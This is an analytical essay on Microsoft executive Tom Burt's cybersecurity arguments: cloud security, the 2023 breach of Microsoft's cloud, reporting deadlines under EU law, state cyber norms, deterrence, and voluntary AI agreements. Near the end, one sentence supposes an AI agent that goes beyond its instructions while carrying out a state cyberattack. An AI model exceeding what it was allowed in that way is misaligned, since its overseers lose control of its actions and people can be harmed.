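Burt argued that the best AI defence depends on resources that only the large cloud companies have, so he repeatedly advised everyone else to move to the cloud. That advice would make Microsoft money, although he recommended "Microsoft or one of our competitors". Part of his case has nothing to do with AI. A cloud company can repair its own service for all customers almost at once, while customers who run their own machines have to install each update themselves. That argument is stronger now than when he made it, because so many flaws are waiting for a fix.

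Microsoft's own record is a more serious objection. In the June 2023 interview, Burt said that the largest clouds were much more secure than anything an organisation could ever provide on its own premises. That month, the US State Department discovered that Chinese hackers were reading its email in Microsoft's cloud. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that prove a user has signed in. They used it to get into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations.

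The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private-sector experts, published its findings in April 2024. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The board also criticised the company for not knowing how the hackers had got the key.

The intrusion counts against Burt's point about data in particular. Microsoft had its trillions of signals and its algorithms, yet the State Department noticed the intrusion first, through an alert that the department's own staff had written. Central control lets a cloud company protect all its customers at once, but the intrusion shows that one stolen key can also expose many of them. In his October 2023 introduction, Burt praised the security of the cloud but didn't mention the intrusion, which Microsoft had already disclosed.

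Burt was more open a year later, admitting in the 2024 edition that "even Microsoft" had been the victim of attacks. Microsoft (2024) repeats the line on the report's web page. Burt pointed to the Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve Microsoft's own security that the company had announced in November 2023, five months before the board reported. His admission answers the charge of silence, but he blamed "well-orchestrated attacks by determined and well-resourced adversaries", whereas the board had blamed avoidable mistakes by Microsoft.

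## Burt's call for rules, consequences and cooperation

In October 2023, Burt asked for closer alliances between companies and governments and for consistent regulation. A year later, he put more weight on punishing states that carry out cyberattacks. He did not expect better software, with or without AI, to solve the problem. His demands concern hacking in general, so he could have made them even if generative AI had never appeared.

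### Reporting deadlines and unpatched flaws

In his signed introduction to Microsoft's 2023 report, Burt welcomed many of the new cybersecurity laws. But he complained that some required companies to report incidents too quickly, and that requirements conflicted between agencies and between countries. He gave details that month in Microsoft's podcast episode *Public Sector Future WWPS EP58 Tom Burt*, where he also explained his views on AI. Microsoft had supported a US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report an incident. Other jurisdictions wanted reports within 24 hours, or even six.

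Burt didn't name those jurisdictions. India has required reports within six hours since 2022, and the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy and health, requires an early warning within 24 hours. Burt argued that investigators very rarely know so soon who the attacker is, how they got in or how to get them out. He said rushed reports distract the people responding to the intrusion and leave governments with "massive, useless databases" of inaccurate information.

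His argument is strong against requiring a full report within six hours, but weaker against the European rule. In the first day, NIS2 requires a warning that says only whether the incident looks malicious and whether it could affect other countries. A fuller assessment is due at 72 hours, the deadline Burt preferred. He didn't discuss how even an early warning with little detail can help the authorities alert the next victim.

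He objected more strongly to a draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices. The draft would have made manufacturers report any flaw that attackers were already exploiting to the EU's cybersecurity agency, even if no patch existed yet. Burt thought this would put everyone at greater risk, because attackers needed only hours to exploit a disclosed flaw. The draft did not require publication, however, so the real dangers were that the reports would leak or that governments would use them for their own hacking. More than 50 security specialists also objected, citing both dangers in an open letter in October 2023.

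EU lawmakers adopted the final act in October 2024 and kept the 24-hour deadline. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU agency, and the national team can hold back details for security reasons. These duties took effect on 11 September 2026.

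Burt therefore did not get the timing he wanted, though the act does offer some protection against leaks. Microsoft seems to have accepted the result. In the 2025 edition, it called the act a landmark that could become the "gold standard" for cybersecurity, and said the company was contributing guidance to help manufacturers comply. Like Burt, it still wanted consistency, and urged governments to standardise deadlines, definitions and formats for incident reports. It proposed that they do this through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

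Attackers have since become faster, which strengthens both sides of the argument. A leaked report would now do harm sooner. But the act covers only flaws that someone is already exploiting, and other users now have less time to protect themselves. Microsoft's in-house team of test attackers also says that "a patch is also a disclosure", so waiting for a patch doesn't keep a flaw secret for long.

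### The rules that already existed

On the podcast, Burt blamed the rise in state attacks on the lack of any agreed norms of conduct "with enforcement of some kind". The mention of enforcement matters because norms already existed. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour online, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Among other things, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers operate from its territory. The norms don't forbid espionage, and no body has the job of deciding whether a state has broken them.

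They also leave room for argument about Volt Typhoon, one of the cases that worried Burt most. In his 2023 introduction he singled out this Chinese group, which had got into communications companies and other critical infrastructure in Guam and the United States. Microsoft suspected that such groups were preparing for a future conflict. Gaining access to a power company's network does not in itself damage anything, so a government could claim that it had kept to the 2015 wording.

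In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty in which governments would promise not to attack civilians, companies or critical infrastructure in peacetime. They would also report software flaws to the manufacturer instead of hoarding them, and an independent body would investigate attacks and publish the evidence. Governments did not take up the idea.

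In April 2018, 34 companies including Microsoft signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a voluntary pledge to protect customers everywhere and not to help governments attack innocent people. That November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, nine voluntary principles open to governments, companies and campaign groups. Microsoft backed it from the start. The United States joined only in 2021, and Russia and China have not joined. Neither pledge carries a penalty, so Burt's complaint about norms applies to these pledges, which Microsoft promoted, as much as to the UN's norms.

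### Deterrence by denial and by consequences

In his October 2024 summary for Microsoft, Burt wrote that to deter attackers, companies had to do more to keep them out and governments had to impose consequences for "the most harmful cyberattacks". He thought neither measure would succeed alone. He wrote that international norms had received a great deal of attention but "lack meaningful consequence for their violation", and that state attacks had grown in volume and aggression.

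Deterrence by denial works if attacks fail so often that they stop being worth the effort. In April 2022, Russian military hackers planted malware at a Ukrainian energy company to switch off electrical substations. Ukraine's emergency response team and the Slovak security company ESET found it in time and prevented a blackout. This didn't deter the group, which, according to the security company Mandiant, caused a power cut that October during a wave of missile strikes.

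Consequences deter attackers who expect to be punished even when their attacks succeed. In April 2026, the United States secured the extradition of Xu Zewei, a Chinese national accused of hacking for the Chinese state. The Washington think tank FDD called such an extradition rare. Italian police had arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025 over attacks in 2020 and 2021, including a mass hack of Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Xu's lawyer says he is a victim of mistaken identity. The case may discourage other hackers from travelling to countries that would extradite them. It is a much weaker deterrent to a government, which loses little when one alleged hacker goes to court five years after the attacks.

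### Whether punishment deters states

Some scholars think Burt's proposal can't work. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argued in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that states are in constant contact online and gain from many small operations, each too minor to provoke serious retaliation. They thought threats of punishment suited rare, catastrophic acts such as a nuclear strike, and favoured responding to steady hacking by continually disrupting the hackers' operations, an approach US Cyber Command adopted in 2018.

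Attribution is another difficulty, because investigators may need months to establish who was behind an attack, and governments make it harder by using criminals. Burt reported in 2024 that Russia appeared to have outsourced some of its spying on Ukraine. That June, a suspected criminal gang had used widely available malware to break into at least 50 Ukrainian military devices. To punish Russia for that, a government would have to identify the gang and prove that Russia had hired it.

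Some states also have little left to lose. Burt said on the podcast that North Korea had stolen hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, apparently to pay for missiles. The country was already under heavy sanctions, which is partly why it needs the money.

The best evidence for Burt's side comes from China. The United States charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 with stealing from American companies, and was threatening sanctions by the summer of 2015. That September, President Xi Jinping promised that China would not steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. The security company FireEye then reported a steep fall in break-ins by Chinese groups. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, and FireEye thought a reorganisation of the Chinese military had contributed. By 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The pressure probably led to a pause only in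 commercial theft, and neither country had offered to stop spying on governments.

Part of the scholars' objection doesn't apply to Burt's proposal, since he wanted punishment only for the most harmful attacks. That also limits what his proposal could achieve. He said on the podcast that most state attacks are espionage, so most would continue even if punishment stopped every attack on a power grid or hospital.

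Disruption has a better record, though its effects fade without constant work. In 2023 the Digital Crimes Unit, part of Burt's division, targeted pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing network security that ransomware gangs often use. According to Microsoft's 2025 edition, the unit sent over 238,000 takedown notices after the first seizures. The average number of servers controlling the pirated copies fell by 68 percent, and their average lifespan fell from 49 days to 18. From March 2025 the number of servers began to rise again, sharply in China. A government that disrupts a hacking group can also still charge its members.

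Other scholars think Burt was too impatient with norms. The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that rules for a new technology take a long time to develop, pointing out that the first nuclear arms control agreements came almost two decades after Hiroshima. The rise in attacks since 2015 doesn't prove that the norms failed, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them. Burt could reply that nuclear states held back because they feared destruction, and that hackers have no equivalent fear. But punishment itself depends on norms, because governments can rally allies against an attack much more easily when everyone has already agreed that such attacks are wrong.

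### Whether a company should propose the rules

Critics have also questioned whether Microsoft should propose rules for governments. It is unelected, and it would have benefited from the Digital Geneva Convention, which would have barred state hackers from targeting technology companies. The best defence is that attacks between states take place largely on companies' systems, so companies often see them first and hold much of the evidence. Any treaty Microsoft proposes would also need governments to sign it. In 2025, the company accepted a further limit on its role by opposing retaliatory hacking by private firms, since punishing states "will always need to be led by governments".

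The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss on reporting. A company that sells software worldwide saves money if every country has the same rules, and it avoids embarrassment if it can fix a flaw before telling anyone. A recent serious breach of its own cloud gave Microsoft more reason than most to care about deadlines. Still, Burt supported mandatory reporting within 72 hours, and the independent specialists who wrote to EU lawmakers shared his concern about unpatched flaws. His case for 72 hours over 24 deserves more suspicion, because waiting can harm other potential victims.

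### What has changed since Burt's last report

In the 2025 edition, Microsoft made Burt's general demand for consequences more specific. It urged governments to name the states behind attacks more regularly and to say which law or norm each attack had broken. It also wanted them to announce red lines, with penalties that increase from espionage to preparation for future attacks to destruction. Including espionage went beyond Burt's "most harmful" attacks, and scholars of deterrence would find that part least realistic.

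The company also proposed a list of state sponsors of ransomware, modelled on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The list would put pressure on governments that let gangs operate from their territory, and might allow victims to sue those governments. Microsoft welcomed the growing use of indictments and sanctions, but described the EU's use of sanctions as uneven. In its list of the latest edition's main points, Microsoft made vaguer demands for 2026, asking for "clearer rules, credible accountability, and sustained cooperation".

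Governments have made some progress on commercial spyware. Burt warned on the podcast about companies that sell hacking tools to any government willing to pay. In April 2025 the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks led by Britain and France, produced a code of practice for governments on the trade in such tools. The code is voluntary, like the norms before it. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord has taken part in the talks and called for more oversight of the industry.

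UN member states agreed in July 2025 to set up a permanent forum on state conduct in cyberspace, called the Global Mechanism, to replace a series of temporary working groups. It gives governments a regular place to discuss the norms and help poorer countries apply them. But it works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and it has no power to punish anyone. The UN's cybercrime convention, which opened for signature that October, is binding, but it is about pursuing criminals and does not restrain governments' own hackers.

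### Rules for AI

Burt had much less to say about rules for AI. On the podcast he said Microsoft was writing principles for its own responsible use of AI, wanted governments to regulate the technology and was helping them work out how. He didn't name any rule he wanted. His most concrete idea was to keep powerful computing away from bad actors, but open-weight models have since made that less effective.

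Companies were more specific about elections. In February 2024, Microsoft and 19 other technology companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to help people trace where images and recordings came from, to look for fakes on their platforms and to share what they learned. The accord had no penalties. In October 2024, Burt reported that Microsoft had not seen AI content sway audiences, but this is weak evidence that the accord worked, because the fakes may have been unconvincing.

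By 2025, Microsoft wanted governments to set expectations for the use of AI in national security, based on the UN Charter, the laws of war and human rights law. It also asked for new norms as AI agents become more capable. Some of the old norms need little change because they concern an attack's effects. Damaging a hospital's systems breaks the 2015 rule whether a person or an AI agent carries out the attack. It is less clear how far a government is responsible for an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

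Agreements on AI have so far been voluntary, like those on hacking. On 9 November 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and seven other companies joined France, Canada and four more countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text set no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight. Such a framework would have little effect without the United States and China, neither of which had signed the Paris Call.
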